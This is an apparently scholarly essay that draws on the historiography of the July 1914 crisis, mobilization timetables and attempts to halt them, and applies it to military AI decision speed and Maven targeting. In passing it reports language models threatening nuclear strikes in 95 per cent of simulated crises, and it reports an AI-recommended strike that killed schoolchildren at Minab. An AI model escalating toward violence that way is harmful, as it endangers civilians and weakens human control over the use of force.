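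John Röhl, a historian of the same school, still holds a strong version of this thesis. In *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), he describes 1914 as the execution of a "carefully-laid but disastrously miscalculated plan". He also quotes the diary of an admiral who attended the 1912 meeting. The admiral came away dismayed, writing that Moltke had called for an early war but had not proposed the ultimatum to Russia or France that would bring it about. The entry is poor evidence that anyone had settled on a plan.

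Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found several that do not support the text. Fischer cites a memorandum of 14 December 1912 to show that Bethmann Hollweg wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war, but in it the chancellor wrote that the army's and navy's proposals looked "entirely unfeasible", and he forbade any press campaign for them. Nearly all historians have since given up the claim about the 1912 meeting, and in 1988 Fischer denied that he had ever made it. Germany also prepared rather little for the war it was supposedly planning. On the eve of war it spent about 3.5 per cent of its national income on the military, and it had made few economic preparations for a long conflict.

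In a reply to Trachtenberg in the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland makes a case against Germany that does not depend on the 1912 decision. He asks how each government would have ranked the possible outcomes. The table gives his rankings for late June 1914, including the ranking he thinks Trachtenberg's argument implies.

| Government | Outcomes from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Germany, as Trachtenberg's argument implies | local Balkan war; negotiated settlement; status quo; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |
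| Germany, according to Copeland | continental war with allies; local Balkan war; negotiated settlement; status quo; continental war without allies |
| France, according to Copeland | status quo; negotiated settlement; continental war with allies; continental war without allies |

Game theorists call the preferences in the top row "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. In Copeland's account, Germany has "deadlock" preferences, meaning it prefers war to any settlement on offer. An extra week helps a government with chicken preferences because it gives both sides time to back down, whereas a deadlocked government would use the week to arrange to fight on better terms.

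Copeland's strongest evidence is the German declaration of war on Russia on 1 August. Germany did not expect to fight Russia in earnest for weeks, so it had no military reason to declare war that day. The civilian leaders hid the planned declaration from every senior officer except Moltke. The ultimatum of 31 July had threatened Russia only with German mobilization. Copeland concludes that Berlin wanted to prevent a last-minute deal between Russia and Austria-Hungary. He adds that a German Foreign Office official let slip on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would back down. When news came on 1 August that France might stay neutral, Moltke exclaimed, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well."

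This shows fairly clearly what Moltke wanted, though his only war plan was also falling apart at the time. The evidence on Bethmann Hollweg is thinner. On 8 July he told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that Germany could win a war that came "from the East", and that if no war came, Germany "still" had a chance of splitting its opponents' alliance. Copeland takes "still" to mean that Bethmann saw peace as second best, but a chancellor who found either outcome acceptable might have said the same. Bethmann's plea to Vienna on 30 July is also hard to reconcile with a preference for continental war, unless he sent it mainly for the record.

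The historian Stephen Schuker reaches a view close to Copeland's through a different argument. He argues that talk of preventive war in France and Russia stayed largely among soldiers, who had little power there, whereas in Germany the governing elite acted on it. Turner, by contrast, regards the German ultimatum as an act of aggression only in a technical sense. Mulligan's survey for 1914-1918-online, *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, describes a century in which each consensus proved fragile and short-lived, and the question of guilt may never be settled.

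There is more agreement about the timetables. Copeland rejects most of Trachtenberg's conclusions but credits him with refuting the idea that "the ball was rolling" and nobody could stop it. Both say that negotiations were under way in the last days of July and that leaders could have accepted a settlement.

Evidence of what German officers expected also supports the view that leaders chose war. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Some later studies by the general staff judged the planned encirclement of the French army "absolutely unachievable". Holger Herwig, a historian of the German army, collected much of this material in 2002 and has argued that a small group of men in each capital deliberately chose war. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations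 Theory* (2007), the political scientist Keir Lieber argued that if German leaders expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway, neither an illusion of quick victory nor a runaway crisis can explain their decision.

Jack Snyder, whose own work had blamed the offensive war plans, replied to Lieber in 2008 that a deliberate choice for war does not refute the older theory. German leaders feared Russia's growth and thought they had better odds attacking soon than defending later. Their beliefs about attack and defence are part of the reason they thought so. Lieber's evidence therefore weakens the claim that war came by accident more than the claim that faith in the offensive helped cause it.

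### Fighting now or fighting later

If leaders chose war, the motive historians cite most often is prevention. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". The soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later. Railways mattered to this reasoning, though not because of daily timetables. On 6 July 1914 Riezler recorded the chancellor's worry that Russia's extension of its strategic railways into Poland was making Germany's position untenable. Those lines would take years to finish, so a few days' pause in late July would have made no difference to them.

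Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, told the government during the crisis that France would never find a better strategic moment. On 6 August, after the war had begun, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because peace would leave Germany as powerful as before. In November 1912 Sukhomlinov had told the Russian prime minister that war was unavoidable and that it would be "profitable" to begin it soon.

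Some of these men did not fully believe what they said. Castelnau wrote privately that the army would be in better technical shape in a year. In July 1914 Sukhomlinov took a hard line in meetings but let Sazonov know through other channels how weak Russia was. Their statements are better evidence of what officials felt they had to say than of a wish for war.

Copeland objects to the parallel on grounds of definition. He argues that in a true preventive war, a government could keep the peace but gives it up because that peace would lead to decline. French leaders in late July thought Germany had already made peace impossible. They were comparing a war with allies to a war without them, and anyone would prefer the first. They had good reason to want more time, since Russia's build-up was unfinished, and at the end of July France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border. Copeland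 is persuasive because most of Trachtenberg's French quotations come either from the final days, when war looked certain, or from soldiers who had no power to start one.

Whether the German fear was reasonable is a separate question. Schuker points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis thinks their worry does not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations.

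### Crises that did not end in war

Preemptive war seems to be much rarer than writing about 1914 suggests. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter defined a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, three met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

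Reiter's explanation is that a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies and support at home. France and Germany both tried to avoid looking like the aggressor in July 1914, which fits this well.

Three cases in 67 is about 4 per cent, and if Copeland is right about German motives, the First World War should come off the list. However, the count includes only wars that happened, so it cannot show how many crises came close, or how often governments stayed out of danger by building forces that could survive a first strike. It also treats all wars alike, however many people they killed, and the First World War, if it belongs on the list, killed millions.

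*Why 1914 but Not Before* (2021), a comparative study by Jack Levy and William Mulligan, examines why war between the leading powers broke out in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis. Levy describes the First World War as improbable in one important sense, because wars between these powers had been growing less frequent. They had also come through dangerous crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–09 and the Balkans in 1912–13 without fighting each other. Their armies already depended on railways, reservists and prepared schedules. If schedules were enough to cause a war between the leading powers, one of these crises should have led to one.

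The closest comparison to July 1914 is the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia kept forces on a war footing along their common border for months without going to war. Copeland argues that this was because Germany held its ally back. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg wrote to the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, that forcing a solution then would be "an error of incalculable magnitude", because conditions might improve. Moltke wrote to Conrad the same day that a European war had to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". In July 1914 Germany urged Austria-Hungary on instead.

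Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that Russia and France had changed as well. Pyotr Stolypin, the Russian prime minister who was assassinated in 1911, believed Russia must avoid war at all costs. His successor, Vladimir Kokovtsov, opposed military measures that Sukhomlinov wanted in November 1912, and lost his post early in 1914. From 1912, Poincaré's government let Russia understand that France would fight beside it in a war that began over Serbia.

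The comparison strongly suggests that political decisions made the difference between 1912 and 1914, but Germany's war plans had also changed. In the winter of 1912, Germany still had a schedule for an eastern war. By 1914, its plan had become more rigid, and the political will to avoid war had weakened.

### Railways, cyber capabilities and AI

Gavin applies this history to modern technology. He writes that railways did not cause the First World War, and he advises governments to study an opponent's politics before its equipment. He still thinks comparing railways with cyber capabilities is useful, as long as the differences get as much attention as the similarities. The table lists his main points, and its last column extends them to military AI, which he does not discuss.

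| | Railways in 1914 | Cyber capabilities | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in fighting | Delivered the soldiers and guns that decided battles | Most effective alongside conventional forces | Similar: software acts through the staffs and weapons that use it |
| Civilian use | Transformed trade | Often hard to tell from military use | Similar: the same chips and models serve both |
| Effect on time | Moved armies much faster | Act almost instantly at any distance | Speeds up analysis and planning, but not ships or trucks |
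| Visibility | Lines and wagons that rivals could count | Small, easy to hide, hard to measure before use | Large data centres are visible; what the software can do is not |
| Flexibility | Fixed routes, hard to change | Adapt during a conflict | Easy to update, though rules set in advance may be rigid |
| Source of an attack | Obvious | Easy to conceal | Depends on the weapon |
| Who controls it | States | States and private groups | Costly to develop, cheap to copy |

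Gavin also argues that railways and computer networks both drew societies closer together, which created common interests as well as new vulnerabilities. This applies less obviously to AI, because a program that sorts radar tracks does not connect two countries as a railway or computer network does.

The point about time carries over best, but AI decision support differs from railways in an important way because it speeds up assessment itself. Railways sped up the movement of armies, while ministers went on reading, arguing and sending telegrams at much the same pace as before. Gavin observes that the ability to assess and share information in 1914 did not keep up with the trains. Faster assessment may help leaders keep pace with events, or it may lead them to expect decisions as quickly as the analysis.

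The comparison with 1914 is weakest on mobilization, which Gavin considers the biggest difference. When Russia mobilized, posters went up in the streets, and any intelligence officer knew what a troop train was for. It is far less clear who is "mobilizing" a cyber capability or what that would look like, and the same is true of a software update that lets a missile battery respond faster. In July 1914, states escalated in response to preparations they detected and exaggerated, so preparations that rivals cannot see might provoke fewer counter-measures, but they also cannot reassure anyone. Gavin notes that arms control has worked by counting and verifying equipment. A government that cannot count its rival's capabilities may assume the worst about them.

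Two of Gavin's worries are less serious when AI guides ordinary weapons. The victim of a missile aimed by software can usually still work out who fired it from where it was launched. A state using AI on a large scale also still needs launchers, ships and crews, which can be seen by satellite. Both worries apply fully when AI writes code to attack a network.

Gavin acknowledges that three features of cyber capabilities could make a crisis worse: the source of an attack is hard to identify, conflict moves faster, and the capabilities can change during the fighting. An attack on an opponent's communications might blind its leaders, which would give both sides a reason to strike first.

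### Choosing against a deadline

Trachtenberg and Copeland show that leaders had choices up to the end, but this does not mean that the risks of each choice stayed the same. Rauchensteiner dates the change to Russia's partial mobilization. Until then, Austria-Hungary could have stopped or rerouted its troop trains without losing much time. Afterward, he writes, the "mechanics of the operational planning" came to the fore, and every military leader pressed for the next step to get ahead of the others. Berchtold, apparently under Conrad's influence, now thought that both Austria-Hungary and Germany had to mobilize fully.

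Russian ministers faced the same problem when their generals advised against partial mobilization. According to *Russian Mobilization*, a first-hand account of the crisis, the officers warned that if Russia mobilized only against Austria-Hungary and Germany joined in the next day, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and along East Prussia. Ministers had no independent way to check this. A minister who wanted a settlement as much as he had a week earlier now heard that waiting for one might lose the war.

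An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose a government values a disappointing settlement at −10, a war in which it mobilizes today at −80, and a war in which it mobilizes a day late at −100. Waiting a day is worthwhile only if diplomacy then has more than about a 22 per cent chance of success. If the delay does little military harm, so that a late war is worth −82, a chance of 3 per cent is enough. If diplomacy has a 10 per cent chance, the government mobilizes in the first case and waits in the second, although it values the settlement equally and chooses freely in both.

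If a government values a war fought today, set at 0, above the settlement, as Copeland believes Germany did, it will not wait however likely the talks are to succeed, and removing the deadline changes nothing. Military AI that makes a delay of a day or an hour more harmful is therefore most dangerous in the hands of leaders who would rather have peace. Such leaders can still refuse to act, as Bethmann Hollweg and Sazonov could have done, but they will need better prospects for the talks before they take that risk.

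## The case that faster information gives leaders more time

Some soldiers see 1914 as a reason to make decisions faster. On 6 November 2020 Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the US Marine who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke at *Enabling the 21st Century Operator* (2020), an online event run by CSIS, a Washington research institute. According to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*, he began with the cavalrymen of 1914 who rode with lances at machine guns. Their commanders had used trains and telephones but had not understood how the same industries had changed the battlefield. Groen fears that a staff planning by hand would be similarly outmatched by an opponent with AI.

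His argument is about battles rather than diplomacy, but it bears on the July crisis because armies free of the "cult of the offensive" would have had less reason to hurry. However, officers already had the evidence from the Russo-Japanese War and misread it, so getting it sooner would not have helped.

### The observe-orient-decide-act cycle

Groen bases his case for speed on a model that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed to explain why some fighter pilots won dogfights in the Korean War. In the model, each pilot observes the situation, orients himself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. He then repeats the cycle because his and his opponent's actions have changed the situation. Boyd concluded that the aircraft's performance mattered less than how easily the pilot could see what was happening and respond. Officers call this cycle the OODA loop and apply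 it to whole headquarters. A pilot can complete it in a second, while a staff may need hours or days.

A lead in this cycle grows over time. Suppose a staff needs 24 hours to get from a first report to an order, and the enemy needs eight. By the time the order goes out, the enemy has moved three times, and the staff may be reinforcing a position it has already lost. The standard example is France in 1940. The French army had more tanks than the German army, and most carried better guns, but German commanders decided faster, partly because the Germans put radios in as many vehicles as they could.

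Groen had seen slow staff work as an intelligence officer. He described briefing commanders from charts he had built the day before, and sending small units into dangerous places without current intelligence. The United States could usually get away with this against the Taliban, but he does not expect that to be true against a modern army. He wants AI to take over what Breaking Defense (2021) called the staff's "cognitive grunt work", such as watching surveillance video and tracking units and supplies. Fewer people would then need to talk over the radio, which would make a command post harder for an enemy to find. That could help in a crisis, since a leader who expects his headquarters to survive an attack has less reason to act before one comes.

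In July 1914, German intelligence officers took about a day and a half to accept the first reports of Russia's secret preparations, about a third of the time left before Russia ordered general mobilization. A quicker assessment could have let Bethmann Hollweg press Vienna sooner to accept mediation, but it would also have let Moltke argue sooner that Germany was falling behind.

### A time budget

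If a government must answer by a certain hour, its leaders can deliberate only in the time left after their staffs have collected and analysed the reports. Faster staff work therefore gives them more time to deliberate.

The table shows a government with 48 hours to respond, the time Austria-Hungary gave Serbia. The other hours are invented, but the second column assumes that analysis is 36 per cent faster. Planning teams using AI agents made a gain of that size in one test, and their work was at least as good as that of control groups, according to *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026). The figure accompanied publicity for an e-book by Scale AI, which sells such software.

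| Hours spent on | By hand | With faster analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | 15 | 15 |
| Analysing them | 25 | 16 |
| Deciding | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 48 |

Cutting nine hours from analysis gives leaders seventeen hours to decide instead of eight. Their time more than doubles because deciding was such a small part of the total. Seventeen hours is enough to sleep, send a proposal to the other capital and read the reply.

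Other evidence suggests that larger savings are possible. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps officers select targets, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. This is a saving in staff, and it does not show how many hours a commander gained. In their case studies of ammunition supply and the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan each day's air missions, they found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that only one unit has. An analysis tool cannot shorten the time in the collecting row of the table until that data is easier to get.

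### Understanding an opponent's fear

Leaders also need to use the extra hours well. The political scientists Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help them do so in a nuclear crisis. Their brief appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's collection of policy recommendations from a project funded by the Australian defence department.

Wheeler and Holmes's central idea is "security dilemma sensibility". Leaders who have it are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognize that their own actions may have caused that fear. Wheeler and Holmes suggest that software could help by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss. They test the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was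 cover for an attack.

In 1914, a system that set out every government's moves in order might have shown Sazonov that some of the German measures that alarmed him were a reaction to Russia's own. But he might have ignored this information, since he already knew Russia's preparations were provocative.

Wheeler and Holmes worry that leaders who rely too much on data will neglect the personal contact through which they come to trust each other. They want AI to support direct communication between leaders, with people making the final judgment. Their case is still theoretical, and some evidence points against it. In King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, language models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of simulated crises. A system that suggests an opponent's motives could give leaders a more vivid picture of a hostile opponent as easily as of a frightened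 one.

### Risk as a reason for caution

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Horowitz (2026) questions the assumption in many forecasts of escalation that governments will hand dangerous decisions to software they do not understand. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and armed forces want systems that work. If officials know that an algorithm may fail in conditions nobody could test, they may become more cautious about using it and keep people in the jobs where a mistake would be worst. Horowitz cites the 2022 US nuclear policy review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use.

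The German general staff is a counterexample, because it dropped its only alternative war plan in 1913 and did not tell the chancellor about the planned attack on Liège. So governments do sometimes limit their own choices, or let their generals do it. Horowitz admits that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception to his argument. Caution also depends on a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Benjamin Zala, who also wrote a brief for Erskine's collection, thinks AI could increase this confidence by helping a state detect threats to its own forces.

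Horowitz also argues that recognizing a missile launch faster could "buy back time" for the person deciding how to respond. More time would let that person reason slowly instead of reacting by instinct, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Whether warning systems would provide that time in practice depends on how they handle false alarms. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can extend decision time.

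Leaders get the full benefit of the extra time only if they know when the software is reliable. Horowitz expects users of new military technology to trust it too much at first, then too little, before they learn what it can do. In the example with the 48-hour deadline, leaders who trust the software too much may approve its answer in an hour and leave sixteen hours unused. Leaders who trust it too little will have their staffs repeat the analysis by hand and lose the nine hours they gained. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it, and many heads of government are probably in this group.

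### When both sides speed up

The subtraction assumes that the deadline doesn't change. If an opponent also uses AI, it may be ready to act sooner, and the government then has to respond sooner. In the example, leaders still gain time to decide as long as the deadline shortens by less than the nine hours their staff saves. If it falls from 48 hours to 36, they have five hours to decide, three fewer than when staff worked by hand.

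HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) treats shorter decision times as a general effect of military AI. Horowitz adds that the fear of losing a conventional war within hours could push governments toward riskier rules for launching nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that automation can remove slack, so that one action leads to the next before anyone can step in.

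This objection is strong because the purpose of Boyd's cycle is to take time away from the enemy. Groen wants a tempo that the enemy cannot match. Confusing an opponent helps in battle, as it helped German commanders against France in 1940. But in a crisis, a government that wants peace needs its opponent to understand what it is doing and to have time to see that a precaution is only a precaution. Confusion in St Petersburg in July 1914 could not have helped anyone in Berlin who wanted to avoid war.

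Recent official statements mostly describe speed as a way to win:

- The US Joint Warfighting Concept holds that the force that thinks better and decides faster will win.
- In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as DefenseScoop reported. He added that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.
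- In August 2026 NATO announced that its version of Maven was fully operational. Its headquarters had used the system in exercises to improve their decision cycle, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).
- Japan's defence ministry said on 27 November 2026 that it would use more AI to speed up decisions and improve operations. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), it also strengthened its language on people, from ensuring "human involvement" to saying that humans bear "ultimate command and responsibility".

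None of these statements includes a promise that leaders will have longer to think. The Japanese policy comes closest, with its instruction that officers not accept AI recommendations blindly, because checking them takes time.

The railways of 1914 show that speed can give one government more time and leave another with less. Falkenhayn could wait two or three days only because Russia mobilized more slowly than Germany. If every army had become faster by the same amount, no government would have gained time.

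Faster analysis gives leaders more time when the deadline depends on how fast ships and trucks can move, which software does not change, or on a date named in an ultimatum. It leaves them less time when the deadline depends on how soon the other side can decide, as in a cyber attack or an exchange of missiles between forces already in range.

### How saved time could reach leaders

Even with a fixed deadline, faster staff work helps only if it speeds up the step delaying the decision. France's president and prime minister were away until 29 July 1914, and faster analysis would not have brought them home sooner. A modern government might similarly be waiting for an ally's answer or a satellite's next pass.

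Checking the software's work must also take less time than the software saves. Nine hours of checking would cancel the gain in the example. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it. An officer under pressure to keep up will be tempted to skip the check, which speeds up his work but gives no one more time to think.

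Faster information would give leaders more time only if the armed forces passed the saved hours up to them instead of using them for more operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as a chance to revisit the 72-hour air planning cycle, which could mean shortening the cycle instead of leaving more time to think within it. A shorter cycle makes sense in a war, where a three-day-old plan may no longer fit the situation. In a crisis, a political leader would have to ask explicitly for the saved hours, because commanders have good reasons to want them.

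Leaders must also want to use the time to seek a settlement, as the governments of July 1914 mostly did not. Finally, the opponent must have some reason to believe the extra hours are going to diplomacy. It cannot see how its rival's staff spends them, and if it assumes the worst, it may speed up its own preparations.

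## Can a military plan be halted once it has started?

Extra hours help a leader only if he can still stop what his army has begun. Two rulers tried to do this in 1914, three days apart. Writers who blame the timetables for the war think it was no longer possible by the end of July, while writers who blame the leaders think it still was.

### The Tsar's reversal

According to Mental Floss, Nicholas II signed two mobilization decrees on the morning of 29 July so that Sazonov could publish one if Austria-Hungary did not halt. By evening his advisers had persuaded him to choose the general one. Dobrorolsky, the head of the army's mobilization section, took the order to the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, where the operators prepared to send it to the military districts.

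Nicholas and Wilhelm II had been exchanging personal telegrams since the early hours of that day, each asking the other for restraint. In the evening a friendly telegram arrived from Berlin, and Nicholas changed his mind. Daily Kos' *WWI The Death of Peace XVI Emperors Talk Men March* quotes him as saying, "I will not become responsible for a monstrous slaughter." Dobrorolsky got the call to stop before the operators had begun sending the order. Russia sent the partial order instead, over Yanushkevich's protest.

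The general order was easy to stop because only a few offices had received it. Its cancellation did little for peace because, like the order, it was secret and could not reassure anyone in Berlin. Wilhelm did learn, from a telegram that Nicholas meant to be calming, that Russia had decided on its military measures five days earlier. According to Daily Kos' *Countdown to World War I July 30 1914* (2014), he complained that the Tsar had been "mobilizing behind my back" and concluded that he had to mobilize as well.

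On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov visited the Tsar and persuaded him to restore the order for general mobilization. Yanushkevich had told Sazonov beforehand that once he received the order, he would leave his office and smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again. He evidently thought the Tsar could stop the mobilization a second time.

The next day Nicholas told Wilhelm that stopping Russia's preparations was now "technically impossible", though he promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued. Stopping would have put Russia at great risk, but it was possible. A second telegram would have reached the military districts as fast as the first. It would also have caught reservists on the road and trains out of place, and the army would have needed days to recover while Germany might be mobilizing. Nicholas's promise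 was realistic, because the Russian plan let an assembled army wait at the frontier.

Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, points out that Nicholas and Wilhelm both said no to war during the crisis, and that the men around them then persuaded them otherwise. He names Sazonov, Yanushkevich, Sukhomlinov and, more surprisingly, the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, as the men who persuaded the Tsar. Nicholas refused general mobilization on the evening of 29 July and agreed to it on the afternoon of the 30th. Russia's railways were the same on both days, so they alone cannot explain why he changed his mind.

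### The Kaiser's question to Moltke

On 1 August, Moltke had taken the signed mobilization order and left Wilhelm when the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Grey would guarantee French neutrality. The ambassador had misread some vague remarks by Grey, who had made no such promise. Delighted, Wilhelm called Moltke back and told him that Germany could now fight Russia alone and "simply march the whole of our army to the east".

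Moltke warned of a disorganized mob without supplies. He also said that the existing arrangements had taken a year of intricate work and that nobody could alter them now. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, who had defeated France in 1870.

As a compromise, the two men agreed that the army would gather in the west as planned and could go east afterwards if France stayed out. Wilhelm wired King George V that he could not countermand mobilization for "technical reasons", the same excuse Nicholas had given him a day earlier. Germany also offered not to cross the French border before 7 p.m. on 3 August. Tuchman observes, in a passage reprinted on the site Weapons and Warfare, that Germany gave up nothing by this offer because its schedule contained no crossing before then.

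Wilhelm did stop one movement. A division at Trier was due to occupy Luxembourg's railways, and he had an aide order it to halt, though Moltke refused to sign the order. In Tuchman's account, a small party had already seized a railway station across the border, and a second party arrived within half an hour to call it back. Late that night a telegram from George V cleared up the misunderstanding about Grey, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked. German troops entered Luxembourg the next morning.

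### What was impossible and what nobody had prepared

Moltke did not consult Hermann von Staabs, the head of the general staff's railway department, who learned of the conversation only after the war. Staabs took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), which has pages of charts, according to a passage quoted by Chicago Boyz (2018). He claimed that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days.

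The figure is not absurd. The western plan used 11,100 trains to carry about 3.1 million men, so a million men would have needed roughly 3,600 trains. Moving them in ten days would have taken 360 trains a day, or about seven double-track lines carrying fifty trains a day each. Staabs would also have had some time to prepare, because the main western concentration was not due to start until the evening of the fifth day. But he was defending his department's reputation eleven years after the event, and nobody ran his timetable. Railway charts also cannot show whether food and shells would have been waiting at the destination, and supply was a large part of Moltke's objection.

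HistoryNet claims that Moltke kept quiet about a complete eastern plan, drawn up as carefully as the western one. This is hard to reconcile with Stein, who dates the cancellation of the "Great Eastern Deployment" to 1913. The general staff had revised that plan every year until then. So in August 1914 its officers had, at best, a timetable more than a year out of date, for an army that had grown considerably under the army law of 1913.

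Germany could not have sent its whole army east at once with its supplies. It could probably have sent four armies there by the middle of August, but this would have been risky, mainly because nobody had kept the plan up to date. Germany lost most of its ability to fight only in the east when Moltke dropped that plan in peacetime, with more than a year to reconsider. The government was neither uninformed nor powerless. Stein notes that the political leaders had explicitly approved the general staff's war planning and so made themselves dependent on it.

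Nobody in 1914 tried to stop a general mobilization after the order had gone out, so the hardest case remains untested. The two attempts to change plans failed for different reasons. The Tsar's advisers persuaded him to give up the option he wanted, which was still available, whereas the Kaiser asked for one that no longer existed.

### Maven and the war with Iran

A modern leader who wants to halt or redirect an attack would deal with a different kind of staff than leaders did in 1914. In the United States, much of the staff's work now goes through the Maven Smart System, targeting software run by Palantir. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which secures long-term funding. NATO has its own version.

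The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that with Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, or more than 400 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the American total at 13,500 strikes and adds that Maven supported almost all of them.

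These rates do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, and review time also depends on how many people share the work. If 20 officers in two twelve-hour shifts had to check 1,000 targets in a day, ten would be on duty at any time and each target would get about 14 minutes. With 200 officers, each would get nearly two and a half hours. Twenty is the size of the Maven staff in the Army corps that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, but it is not a figure from the Iran campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators' time for review was "exceedingly small", but he did not give a number.

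On the first day American forces hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can approve a recommendation without having time to check how old the underlying intelligence is. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

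The strikes continued after Minab, although American commanders were free to pause them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

The war is weak evidence of lock-in, however. The American and Israeli governments chose to start it, and nothing in these accounts suggests that either tried to stop the campaign and was prevented by the software or its schedule. The war is stronger evidence that a fast plan can run out before the fighting ends. In July Admiral Cooper told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, yet Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November. The German plan of 1914 had a similar gap after the expected victory in France. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with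 victory.

### Redrawing a plan in hours

Software can do some of what Moltke called impossible. In the late 1980s the United States began developing the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program for scheduling the movement of troops and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the US military's first significant use of AI. DART did the same kind of work as Staabs's department, and a modern version could produce a new timetable in hours instead of a year.

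A government can redirect an army if it can make a new plan before the troops move. In August 1914 the German railway staff had about five days before the main concentration began, and Moltke said a new plan needed a year. Five days would be enough for a staff that could replan in one. Faster planning would also make it easier to keep spare plans up to date, so a chief of staff could no longer justify having only one plan by saying that a second took too much work.

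A planning program would not necessarily have helped Wilhelm, because Moltke thought the eastern plan was pointless as well as laborious. Such a program produces alternatives only if someone asks for them, and a general who dislikes the smaller option can still keep it from his government, as the Russian generals may have done with partial mobilization.

A new schedule also does not move supplies. If an army's shells, fuel and spare parts are in one region, a program can work out how to get its soldiers to another region within days, but they will arrive before their ammunition. Armed forces have to buy and position duplicate stocks in peacetime, just as they have to maintain alternative plans.

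A new plan made overnight in a crisis also gets its first realistic test only when the troops start to move. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down Soviet missiles. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recounts Parnas's argument that military software becomes reliable only through repair in the field. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers, and the US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Designers would also have to guess at the enemy's weapons, which the enemy could change on the day. AI that writes code can shorten the repairs, but someone still has to notice the fault first, whether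 it is in the software or in the plan.

Lindsay's own argument is about the institutions that use the software. Commercial AI works well because companies have plentiful data and many chances to learn from mistakes, and they operate under laws that people mostly obey. Wars are rare, confusing and lawless by comparison. He therefore expects armed forces that adopt AI to add more fixed procedures around it, and he warns that their administration could become too complex for anyone to manage. In earlier work with the economist Avi Goldfarb, he argued that when machines make prediction easier, human judgment becomes more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to do with the predictions.

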